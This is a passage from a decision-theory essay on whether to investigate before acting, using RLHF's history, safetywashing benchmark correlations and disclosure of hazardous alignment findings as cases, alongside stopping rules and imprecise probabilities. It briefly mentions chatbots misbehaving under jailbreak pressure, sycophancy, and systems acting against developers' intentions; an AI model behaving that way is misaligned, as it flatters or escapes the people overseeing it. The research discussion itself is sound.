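Dividing effects by person gives a similar result. So many small events affect who comes to exist that the donor can hardly identify a future person whom the study makes better off, so each future person drops out of the comparison. Dividing effects by moments in people's lives causes a further difficulty, which DiGiovanni describes for a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some far-future moments exist only in histories where the donation went badly wrong, and the donor can be sure that it harms those. Others exist only in histories where it went unexpectedly well. This gives her one very large collection of moments for which the donation is good and another for which it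 is bad, and no reason to favor either collection.

DiGiovanni is more sympathetic to bracketing than these objections suggest, but he doubts that its verdicts carry as much weight as ordinary ones. If the other effects of saving a life really did cancel out, only the life saved would matter. When he just can't weigh those effects, he still cares about them, and the case for acting feels less urgent. He finds bracketing most persuasive when it concerns people he loves. Even if he can't tell how an act will affect a loved one's life as a whole, sparing that person some pointless pain this week seems clearly right.

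He prefers to draw the line between kinds of reasons. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), he applies bracketing to moral views instead of effects, so that someone whose impartial altruism gives no answer can be guided by her other values. He thinks the boundary between impartial reasons and the rest is less arbitrary than any boundary among consequences. A donor who follows him can still have good reasons to investigate. She may feel she owes it to the families who will sleep under her nets to find out whether the nets are safe. That gives her a reason to study what happens to those families, but not to spend the money on research into the next ten thousand years.

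## Findings that cannot be taken back

Once other people know what an investigation found, nobody can make them forget it. A person who regrets investigating can often undo other parts of it. She can stop paying the researchers, and if she set a bad example by saving, she can start spending.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the choice of whether to develop a piece of wild land to show why irreversible choices call for extra caution, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a dam would be worth 60 units but would flood a valley. The intact valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and everyone will know which within a year. Building now is better than leaving the valley alone for good, which is worth only 50 on average. But waiting a year is worth 80 on average, because people can then keep the valley if it turns out to be worth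 100 and build the dam if it doesn't. They should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than 20 units.

This seems to favour the research-first reply, because someone who expects to learn more should keep her options open in the meantime. In these models, though, the information arrives from outside, nobody takes a risk to get it, and nobody can use it to do damage. Suppose instead that people can find out what the valley is worth only by surveying it, and that the survey's maps would show mining companies where to dig. Mining could then destroy the valley before anyone decides about the dam. Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence removes no options. Research that creates and spreads knowledge removes the option of leaving everybody ignorant, and that option is sometimes valuable.

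### True information that does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his types matter for research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, since a capable physicist who hears that a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out how to build one. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, because a warning about the most dangerous method saves someone who wants to do harm from having to search through countless others.

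In a development hazard, which is broader, progress in some field gives people new powers that do harm even if no particular enemy was waiting to use them. Bostrom's main example is the physics that led to nuclear weapons, but he also mentions that medical advances might contribute to overpopulation by reducing infant mortality. The bednet donor's worry about population therefore also applies to medical research.

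Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how common or serious these harms are. He thinks the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it, since people may invest too little in knowledge even after counting its dangers. But he allows that thinking about threats to human survival could do more harm than good, because someone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it.

### A safety method that became a product

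Alignment research, which tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, is an unusually well-documented case. A system that follows instructions better is safer in one respect but also easier to sell. Companies can spend the revenue building more powerful systems, possibly before anyone knows how to control them.

The method at the centre of the dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward that a programmer has defined. It is hard to define a reward for a goal such as "be helpful", because nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Its first author was Paul Christiano, who also recommended saving money for later. People watched pairs of short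 clips of a program's behaviour and picked the one they preferred. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the first program then trained to score well with the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI then used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. In a 2022 paper, it reported that human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method on conversations. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January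 2023, two months after its release.

A safety technique had made a small model more attractive to users than one over a hundred times its size. Understandably, some people who worried about AI wished that nobody had published the technique.

### The dispute over who sped up what

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He had always expected simple versions of RLHF to fail with very capable systems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of their actions. But he thought researchers had to build the simple version before they could study its failures or test improvements. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so few were interested in fixing its deeper problems.

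He also argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed "wildly" that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought holding RLHF back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what language models could do and then caught up abruptly.

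In the online discussion of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated its effect as equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano found this more reasonable once he understood how broadly the critic was counting. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards that goal.

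These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the two disagreed about how much of its success came from RLHF. Christiano gave most of the credit to its free and convenient chat window and to progress in language models that the public had not yet noticed. In the comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers. Commenters pointed out that the two models may have differed in other ways. One added that companies care less about average performance on tame test questions than about what a model does when people try to make it misbehave.

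Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to provide a test, but both sides of the argument about it relied on weak evidence. The critic relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and thought it behaved too badly for any company to build a business on it. Someone else replied that Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not.

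### What each counterfactual requires

One commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if others would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

His reply is right, but it also limits what the appeal to other developers can show. Suppose the 2017 paper gave both safety researchers and companies the method two years early. A shorter lead would shrink both the benefit from the researchers' use and the harm from the companies' use. If others would soon have found RLHF, the paper mattered less, but that doesn't settle whether its overall effect was good or bad.

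Christiano's case therefore holds only if safety researchers gained more from the early start than companies did. His team worked on the method before it had much commercial value, and he thinks companies would have developed it themselves by the time it did. If so, safety researchers gained several years and companies perhaps only months. But he admits that most of the follow-up research he hoped for didn't work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had misjudged the model size it would need by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime, so the extra years may have been worth little.

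The critic's argument depends on different facts, namely that rivals were slow to find RLHF and that cheaper substitutes were too poor to sell. The critic noted that apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely worked on RLHF at OpenAI, no other leading laboratory had set up its own RLHF programme before ChatGPT came out. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done much the same without him. This did not persuade the critic, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully for doing so.

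In this exchange, "others would have done it" could apply to one researcher or to a whole community. A single researcher can treat her colleagues' behaviour as fixed, and on that assumption her restraint may achieve nothing. But a community deciding whether to work on a method can't count its own members among the people who would have developed it anyway. Each member's work could therefore be nearly replaceable even if the community together brought the method about years early.

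The critic's argument also depends on faster progress being bad. Christiano doubts that a lost week mattered much in 2018, when few people were doing anything to reduce the risks. He expects most of the useful safety work to come later, on systems that are closer to being dangerous. If he is right, the harm depends on when the weeks are lost as well as how many.

### What benchmark studies can measure

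Researchers can't test what would have happened without the 2017 paper, but they can check how closely progress on safety tests follows progress in general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety test. A result of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative result would mean more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

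| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
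| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the tests mostly tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could build a bigger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety.

The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now historical. They also don't settle the dispute over RLHF. A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on the safety test, but not that working on the test makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't show that the work has no commercial value. For example, resistance to jailbreaks is only weakly correlated with general ability in these data, but according to the critic, bad behaviour under pressure from users was the main thing that had held earlier chatbots back.

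Such correlations can be unstable, as a later study shows. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of their tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge tracks general knowledge therefore depends on how researchers score it. The lower correlation had been 0.85 after the first nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests also disappeared when Wang and colleagues went from seven models to eighteen.

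This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the correlation as a safeguard. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues measure it, stays below a set limit. The limit is meant to keep safety money from advancing capabilities, but a project could meet it and still remove the last obstacle to selling a dangerous product.

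*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also argues for a link between alignment and capabilities, but doesn't measure it. It suggests that alignment difficulties may slow the development of capabilities, because companies can't make good use of systems they can't control, whether in products or in automated research. If so, solving an alignment problem would let capabilities develop faster.

Safety findings can also help people misuse AI, even if they don't speed up its development. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that methods for controlling what a model says can also be used for censorship. It still opposes a halt to alignment research, because poorly aligned systems already harm people and more autonomous ones could do far more harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that some alignment techniques may make catastrophic misuse more likely,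 but denies that this alone is a reason to give up on alignment.

### A finding whose sign is open

A made-up example shows how these disagreements affect a decision. Suppose a researcher has found a method that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point if every developer used it. The method would also improve AI products and speed up the arrival of the next generation of systems, leaving less time for other safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability for safety research before more capable ones replace them.

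If publishing took two to ten weeks away from other safety work, and each lost week added 0.1 to 0.3 points of risk, publishing would add 0.2 to 3 points of risk.

| Weeks lost | Risk added | Net change in risk from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| 10 | 1 to 3 | 0 to +2 |

If the researcher can't narrow down either figure, publishing might lower the risk by 0.8 points or raise it by 2, so publishing and withholding are incomparable. If she knew that publishing would lose only two weeks, she should publish. If she knew it would lose ten, she would have no safety reason to publish. If she knew it would lose five, she would also need to know how much each week is worth.

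She could study the question further, but the study has risks too. To estimate the weeks lost, she has to find out how much the method improves a product and how easily a rival could copy it, and a rival would like to know both. A leaked report that the method is commercially powerful would be an attention hazard, and it would do the most damage if she had decided not to publish.

Suppose that publishing either lowers the risk by 0.8 points or raises it by 2, and that her probability for the good case ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. A perfect study would let her publish only in the good case. If the probability of that case is 0.2, this plan lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16 points, compared with keeping the method secret. But if the study leaks in the bad case, everyone gets the method anyway. Each percentage point of leak probability reduces this benefit by 0.016 points, so the study is better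 than permanent secrecy at every probability in her range only if the chance of a leak is below 10%. The study is better than publishing at once across the whole range even if a leak is much more likely than that. With a leak chance of 10% or more, she may therefore have a clear reason not to publish now but no clear reason to study whether to publish later.

### Keeping a finding private

By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the researcher should lean towards silence, because she can publish a secret finding later but can't make a published one secret again. This is an advantage of the low-footprint research that DiGiovanni describes, but it depends on the finding staying secret and on delay doing little harm.

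Discussing military research, Bostrom suggests that a country may be able to stay only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals before the details leak. If so, faster research doesn't widen its lead and only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. The same applies to a laboratory that makes discoveries faster than it can guard them. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable.

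The losses from delay can't be recovered either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how developers should divide their computing power. In its model, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, so early knowledge protects more than late knowledge does. If a method would have made five successive generations of systems safer and the researcher releases it after the third, the protection it would have given the first three is permanently lost. Withholding the method, unlike leaving the valley alone, is therefore not a neutral way to wait.

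Private work also gets no outside review. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the researcher's safety method contains a serious flaw, which outside experts would catch 80% of the time and her own colleagues 40% of the time. The chance that developers rely on a flawed method is then 6% with outside review and 18% without it. If relying on a flawed method adds 5 percentage points of risk, secrecy adds 0.6 points, more than half the benefit expected from the method.

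Alignment research already receives little independent scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an outside replication, audit or attack on its main claim. Navaie coded the sample alone, and ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but even the upper end of the statistical range for the share of papers citing such a check is only about 28%. This shortage exists among published papers, so openness doesn't guarantee scrutiny, but secrecy makes most of it impossible.

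### Publishing part of it

Researchers can instead share most of what they learn and restrict the dangerous part. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that a team that believes it has built a conscious system generally not release the full technical details, because others might copy the system and mistreat it. The team could still share them with vetted experts and authorities. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for AI safety research and a procedure for deciding whether a result is hazardous. *Misalignment or misuse?* asks only that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious or irresponsible people.

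Such rules are good at containing data hazards, where the danger lies in a sequence or a blueprint, but they do much less about idea hazards. The core of RLHF fits in a sentence. The most useful thing a competitor could learn from the 2017 paper may have been that an hour of human judgment was enough, and a summary for the general public would have revealed that too.

How developers decide what counts as safety research also matters. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety research more important. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Both policies sort research by its purpose, and under such a policy RLHF would probably have counted as research to share.

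Anyone who sets up restrictions also has to decide who will apply them. Bostrom notes that such policies have often served special interests, and that insiders with access to secrets tend to gain status from them. A company can cite safety to withhold a result that would embarrass it or help a competitor. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws on a long conflict of this kind in computer security to argue that products become more robust when outside researchers have access to them. Many prominent AI tools have terms of service that forbid or discourage finding and reporting flaws. Shutting these researchers out doesn't make them go away, and it leaves them without an agreed way to report what they find.

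### Choosing what to discover

A researcher can avoid some of these problems through differential development, which means favouring questions whose answers do more for safety than for capability. In the invented case, a method with the same safety benefit that lost only a third as many weeks would add at most one point of risk, so publishing it could not make things worse on any function. This is the most attractive of the remedies because it doesn't require anyone to keep secrets.

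It does require a way to tell beforehand which projects have the better ratio. The benchmark correlations don't measure this, and Ren and colleagues found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide even to the correlations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that as AI systems take over more research, they may speed up safety work less than capability work, because safety is harder to measure. Capability could then pull ahead even in a laboratory that divides its effort evenly.

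It also matters where the computing power for safety research comes from. The reference plan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives 50% of computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capability research slows progress. Existing systems then stay in use for more months, with more chances for someone to misuse them or for the systems to act against their developers' intentions. Those extra months count in the model as a drawback of slowing down, so even taking computing power from capability research has both good and bad effects.

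Researchers who avoid all work with commercial value may also avoid the problems that matter. Christiano objects that an alignment community that refused to work on anything useful would have little engineering experience when it had to put its ideas into practice. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a system does. Such methods would be less useful to censors and terrorists, but perhaps also to companies selling products, which might then have little reason to adopt them.

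## When further investigation stops being worth its cost

A donor eventually has to stop investigating and use what she knows. The standard advice in decision theory is to stop once no further programme of inquiry has an expected gain larger than its cost. A programme can be one study, or a series of studies with instructions about when to break it off. The gain is the value of information, calculated from her present credences. The cost includes the researchers' fees and whatever she loses by acting later.

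### Enough evidence to stop

During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and recording the winner of each round. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account of the standard advice at the time. The advice was to fix the number of rounds in advance, say at 1,000, then call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them and design B superior if A won fewer than 47%. Any result in between meant no verdict. Captain Garret Schuyler thought this could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that the test could stop. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

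Wald's solution tells the experimenter what to do after every observation. She calculates the likelihood ratio of all the results so far. If it has reached an upper limit, A, she stops and accepts the claim. If it has fallen to a lower limit, B, she stops and rejects the claim. Otherwise she makes another observation. For a donor testing whether a programme is good, let α be the chance she will tolerate of funding a bad programme, and β the chance she will tolerate of turning down a good one. The limits are then approximately

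A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

If she tolerates a 5% chance of either mistake, the limits are 19 and 1/19. If each study is right 60% of the time, it changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5, so she stops once one side leads by eight studies. That takes about 37 studies on average, compared with 67 if she fixed the number in advance and went with the majority. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

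Their proof covers only cases in which one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that Wald's test can take longer than a fixed plan if the truth lies between them. If the donor's studies were equally likely to come out either way, she would need 64 of them on average to get a lead of eight, and that lead would be due to chance. This is a danger for questions like the value of a larger population, where the evidence may stay evenly balanced however much there is.

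### Looking more than one study ahead

Wald's limits depend on error rates that somebody has to choose. A donor with precise credences can derive them from the stakes. Suppose the earlier programme is worth either +100 or −100, her credence that it is good is one half, and each study is right 60% of the time.

The first study is worth 10 units. It has an even chance of a favourable result, which would raise her credence to 0.6 and make funding the programme worth 20 units. After an unfavourable result, she would do nothing.

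Now suppose the first result is favourable. One more study would be worth nothing by itself, because even an unfavourable result would only return her credence to one half, where funding the programme is no worse than doing nothing. Two more studies would be worth 4.8 units, because they give her a 24% chance of avoiding a loss of 20. That is the chance that both will be unfavourable, which would lower her credence to 0.4 and make funding worth −20. She needs the last study only if the one before it is unfavourable, so she would pay for 1.48 studies on average. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if each study costs less than about 3.2 units, although a donor who judged them one at a time would stop after the first.

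The best rule for the whole investigation depends on the price:

| Cost of each study | Stop when one side leads by | Average number of studies | Chance of the right choice | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 25.2 | 92% | 29.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 13.4 | 84% | 20.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 69% | 11.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 6 |
| over 10 | no studies | 0 | 50% | 0 |

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* derives rules of this kind by working backwards from the final choice. It also gives a price ceiling for studies of any quality. If the two possible mistakes carry losses of L₀ and L₁, no study is worth buying for L₀L₁/(L₀ + L₁) or more. Here each mistake carries a loss of 100 compared with the right choice, so the ceiling is 50, the value of a perfect study to a donor with a credence of one half.

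Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a little information can be worth nothing even when more would be worth something, as with the worthless second study. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that this depends on the kind of information. If the agent can pick the most useful inquiry of a given size, even a very small one has some value. Size can be measured by how much an inquiry reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. On that measure, the second 60% study is the same size as a 2.9% chance of a perfect study. Yet that chance is worth about 1.1 units, because a perfect study would be worth 40 at this point. So if another ordinary study couldn't change a donor's mind, she may do better to fund a project that will probably fail but would settle the question if it worked.

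### Which question to open first

Wald's test deals with a single question, but a donor usually has several, and each may lead to a different programme. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines someone with a set of closed boxes. Each contains a reward of unknown size, and she has to pay to open it and wait for the result. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward.

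Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", *z*. It is the size of a reward already in hand that would make her indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If opening costs *c*, the reward is *x*, and a unit received after the wait is worth *d* units today, *z* satisfies

*c* = *d* × E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] − (1 − *d*) × *z*,

where E stands for the expected value. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

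In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research, takes one period, and saves the company either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, researching only alpha is worth 55.5 and researching only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58, compared with about 56 for alpha. The company can then stop if omega succeeds and research alpha if it fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 in total, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

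Weitzman concludes that searchers should often look into long shots early, but he assumes that they learn exactly what each option is worth when they inspect it. A donor gets only another report about an option's value. His conclusion would therefore encourage her to begin with the most speculative questions about the far future only if she could recognise a valuable programme when she found one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a line of research contains a programme worth +400. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that the researchers will mistake a programme worth −400 for one worth +400. An apparent success is then worth only about 10 units on average.

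Weitzman also assumes that the boxes are independent and that the searcher can't abandon a project halfway. Neither assumption fits research on long-run effects very well. For example, a finding about the value of a larger population would bear on dozens of programmes at once. Weitzman thinks this kind of connection is a reason to open a box earlier, though he found no simple rule for it. His searcher also can't take a box without opening it, whereas a donor does this whenever she funds a programme nobody has studied. Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that allowing this can change both the order of search and the point at which to stop.

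### When the gain is a range

All these rules compare one number for the gain with one number for the cost. If a donor has imprecise credences, the gain may range from below the cost to above it. Maximality then permits her either to stop or to continue, and her next decision may be no different.

Suppose she has two probability functions. On the first, this year's study is worth 5 units and next year's is worth nothing. On the second, the values are reversed. Each study costs 3 units, so this year's is worth between −3 and +2 after costs, and she may buy it. If the result doesn't tell her which function to trust, she may buy next year's study too. She will then have spent 6 units on research worth 5 on either function, so buying neither study would have been better on both.

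With ten functions, each placing the breakthrough in a different year, she could lose 25 units this way. If there is always another function that places the breakthrough next year, she can go on studying forever. No single function in her set supports such a long investigation. An agent with precise credences who gave the original two functions equal weight would value each study at 2.5 units and buy neither.

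She can also misuse what she learns. The earlier donor, whose probabilities ran from 0.2 to 0.8, could not choose between funding the programme and doing nothing after a 60% study, whatever it found. Maximality would therefore allow her to do nothing after a favourable result and fund the programme after an unfavourable one. That plan is worth between −40 and +20, which is 20 units worse than following the study on every probability function. Nobody comparing whole plans in advance would choose it, but a donor who decides only after seeing the result could end up following it.

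### Keeping to a plan

The simplest repair is to compare whole plans at the beginning, reject any that is worse than another on every function, choose one of the rest and stick to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves, and identifies psychological feasibility as its fundamental problem. A later self may see no reason to follow a plan that she now thinks is a mistake.

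Under maximality, this problem is less serious than it sounds. If abandoning the plan after some finding were better on every function, a plan that included abandoning it at that point would have been better from the start, and she would have chosen that one. So keeping to a well-chosen plan is always permissible, and she mainly has to remember what it was. She must also be able to list the possible findings beforehand, which is a more demanding assumption. DiGiovanni argues from unawareness that she can't, and a crucial consideration in Bostrom's sense is almost by definition something the plan didn't cover. She has to make a new plan whenever she discovers one, and if this happens often enough, she is back to deciding one step at a time.

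### A stricter rule

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several alternatives to maximality. One of them, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best on at least one function in the set. This is stricter than maximality when there are three or more options, but when the donor is choosing only between stopping and continuing, the two rules permit the same options, so E-admissibility would also let her buy both of the studies above.

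Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, usually gives a definite answer. Suppose 60% studies cost 2 units each and the donor's probabilities run from 0.4 to 0.6. She could plan to give up as soon as unfavourable results lead by one, and to fund the programme once favourable results lead by three. This plan is worth at least 3.5 units on every one of her probability functions, so under Γ-maximin she should investigate. If her probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.8, every plan that includes a study has a negative expected value on the most pessimistic function, so she neither studies the programme nor funds it.

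Economists, who call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, have found the same pattern in more general models. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), an agent collects more evidence as ambiguity increases, up to a cutoff beyond which she refuses to learn at all. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, find that an agent who goes by the worst case tends to investigate too long when her uncertainty is modest and may stop too early when it is high, compared with one who has precise credences. This counts against the research-first reply, because the donors who most need to learn something are the ones most likely to stop investigating, or never start, if they follow a cautious rule.

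Γ-maximin can also recommend a plan at the start and forbid it later, as it did in the case of dilation. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses preventing this by using only "rectangular" sets of probability functions. Roughly, a set is rectangular if it includes every combination of a permitted view about which finding will appear with permitted views about what each finding would mean. With a rectangular set, funding the earlier population programme would be worth between −50 and +70 from the beginning, instead of +10 on every function until she sees the study. Her choices would then be consistent, but only because she would be as clueless before the study as after it. It is hard to see how her evidence could justify this change, since she has learned only that the old set led to inconsistent choices.

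### A budget or a deadline

A donor can set a limit on what she will spend on investigation instead of looking for the best moment to stop. This guards against endless study. If she allows herself only one of the ten studies above, she can lose at most 3 units. She doesn't have to foresee every finding to set the limit, and others can easily check whether she has kept to it.

However, her reasons for choosing a particular limit may be weak, and if the limit is too low, she wastes everything she spends. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, a budget for three 60% studies cannot settle her choice. A budget for four can settle it only if all four agree, which has about a 16% chance of happening.

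She also has to decide what to do if the money runs out before the question is settled. The Navy didn't need to worry much about a result between 47% and 53% after 1,000 rounds, because it suggested that the two designs were nearly equally good and the choice mattered little. For a donor whose range still extends both above and below one half, the choice could matter a great deal, because the programme might still do enormous good or enormous harm.

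### Whether "not yet" is neutral

Many people would say that the donor should wait until she knows more. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a rule from the economist Truman Bewley that would support this. One option is the default, and the agent leaves it only for an option she prefers according to her incomplete ranking, which here means one that is better on every function. If the default is to wait, the donor never funds a programme on evidence that leaves the choice open. If the default is to spend nothing on research, she also never buys ten useless studies.

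But Bewley's rule requires someone to choose a default. A foundation that has paid for bednets for twenty years could treat another year of bednets as its default, and a research institute could do the same with another year of research. Given the same evidence, the foundation would keep funding bednets and the institute would keep doing research indefinitely, only because they started in different places.

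Waiting would deserve special treatment if its effects were smaller or easier to assess. For a donor with precise credences, delay just reduces the expected value of funding the programme. Suppose the donor who has one favourable result can get two more studies, each taking a year. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the programme's value, continuing gains her 1.9 units before fees, compared with 4.8 if delay loses nothing. If it loses more than a sixth, she should fund the programme now. Weitzman notes that the factor for delay in his formula can also stand for the chance that an investigation causes a catastrophic accident that wipes out every reward and ends the search. In that case, she should stop investigating if each study carries more than a one-in-six chance of such an accident.

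A clueless donor doesn't even know whether delay makes things better or worse. If a programme is worth between −60 and +60 units and a year's delay loses a tenth of its effects, the delay changes the outcome by between −6 and +6 units. She can't subtract a definite loss from the gain of further study, because the delay might itself do good. In the earlier donation example, keeping the money is worth between −21 and +19 compared with donating, and that range is just as wide if she thinks of keeping it as postponing the donation.

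Short delays are more plausibly neutral than long ones. If a report is due on Friday, the side effects of waiting for it are mostly random and plausibly cancel, as they did for the old lady. Keeping money in a fund for thirty years, however, has systematic effects. The fund grows, its trustees gain influence, other donors adjust their giving, and the families who would have had nets go without. The donor faces complex cluelessness about these effects. Waiting keeps some options open, which counts in its favour when they would otherwise be lost, but it closes others, including protecting this year's children.

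Someone could instead defend her waiting on the moral ground that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. She could then wait by default without assessing total consequences. But this defense fits poorly with the research-first reply, because hiring researchers and publishing their findings are also acts. If she must avoid acts that might cause harm until she knows their long-run effects, she should not fund the research either.

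## Deciding how long to deliberate

Working out a stopping rule takes effort. For the earlier donor who pays 1 unit per study, the best rule is to stop when one side leads by four, which is worth 20.1 units after costs. If she had guessed and stopped at a lead of three or five, she would have got about 19. The calculation therefore improves on a decent guess by about 1 unit, so she should skip it if the effort is equivalent to losing 2 units. However, she can't know how small the improvement is without doing the calculation.

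Estimating beforehand what the calculation will be worth also takes effort, so she would have to decide how much effort to put into the estimate, then how much to put into that decision, and so on. The economist John Conlisk described this regress in "Why Bounded Rationality?" (1996). For any problem P, let F(P) be the problem of how best to solve P when thinking takes effort. Solving F(P) takes effort too, which leads to F(F(P)), and the theory has no rule for where to stop.

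### A regress without long-run effects

This regress can arise even if all the consequences are over by the evening. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines someone who can take either $100 or a sum that depends on a complicated formula. In one version, the sum is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so she has all the information she needs, but she hasn't worked out whether it is prime. She could try some arithmetic, look for a computer program, or buy a book to help her choose a program, and she may not know how long any of these would take.

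If she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, the two options look equally good, and a reliable test would be worth $50 to her. If she instead knows that only about 1 in 1,150 numbers of this length is prime, and believes this one was picked at random, she would value the uncertain sum at about $199.83 and the test at less than nine cents. So the value of more thinking depends on how much she has already worked out.

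Standard expected-value theory does not address how long to deliberate because it assumes people already know everything their information implies. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

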